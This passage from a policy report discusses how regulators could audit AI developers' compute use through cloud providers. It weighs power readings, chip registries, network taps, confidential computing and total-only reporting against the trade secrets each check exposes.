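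If a developer owns its data centres, the auditor has no outside supplier's logs to compare with the developer's. Heim and colleagues warn that false reports are a particular risk in this case and when a developer and a cloud provider have close financial ties. They suggest protection for whistleblowers, direct inspections, and perhaps rules to keep large cloud providers independent of their customers.

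### What the checks would reveal

The more a check shows about how a developer uses its chips, the more it threatens the developer's secrets.

| Check | Main use | Information exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Reports of each customer's total | Finding runs split over several clouds | A developer's total compute and perhaps the timing of its next model |
| Chip registry and inspections | Finding missing or fake chips | The location and size of each cluster |
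| Power readings for each rack | Testing claims that chips were idle | When the customer was busy and perhaps whether it was training |
| Network taps | Checking that the declared job is the one that ran | Data passing between chips, including parts of the model |
| Code, data and job records | Establishing what each job was for | The developer's most valuable secrets |

Contracts already restrict some auditing of cloud compute. Under its agreement with OpenAI, CoreWeave could not use detailed measurements to classify OpenAI's jobs unless OpenAI agreed or a law overrode the contract. A US law that required more than compute totals and capacity would face constitutional objections.

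Confidential computing may reduce the conflict. A protected part of the chip could confirm one fact about a job, such as the amount of compute it used, without revealing the code or data. Heim and colleagues note that some modern chips have the necessary features, but developers have not yet fully tested them for this use. Baker and colleagues are doubtful about relying on existing chips, because researchers have repeatedly broken similar protections. Intel counted 55 vulnerabilities in its own and AMD's versions in 2024. Baker and colleagues suggest that inspectors could instead analyse sensitive data on a small, separate cluster. The inspectors would supply the machines, and the developer would control the building and check that only the agreed result left it.

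A simpler compromise is to give the regulator only totals at first. Heim and colleagues suggest that providers could make general usage figures available on request and keep more detailed records confidential unless an investigation required them. In the example, the regulator would receive the four lines of the reconciliation and ask for rack-level power readings only if the provider could not explain the missing 29 million hours. The provider would have to keep those readings in case the regulator asked for them, which could mean storing them for most of a year if it reported every six months.
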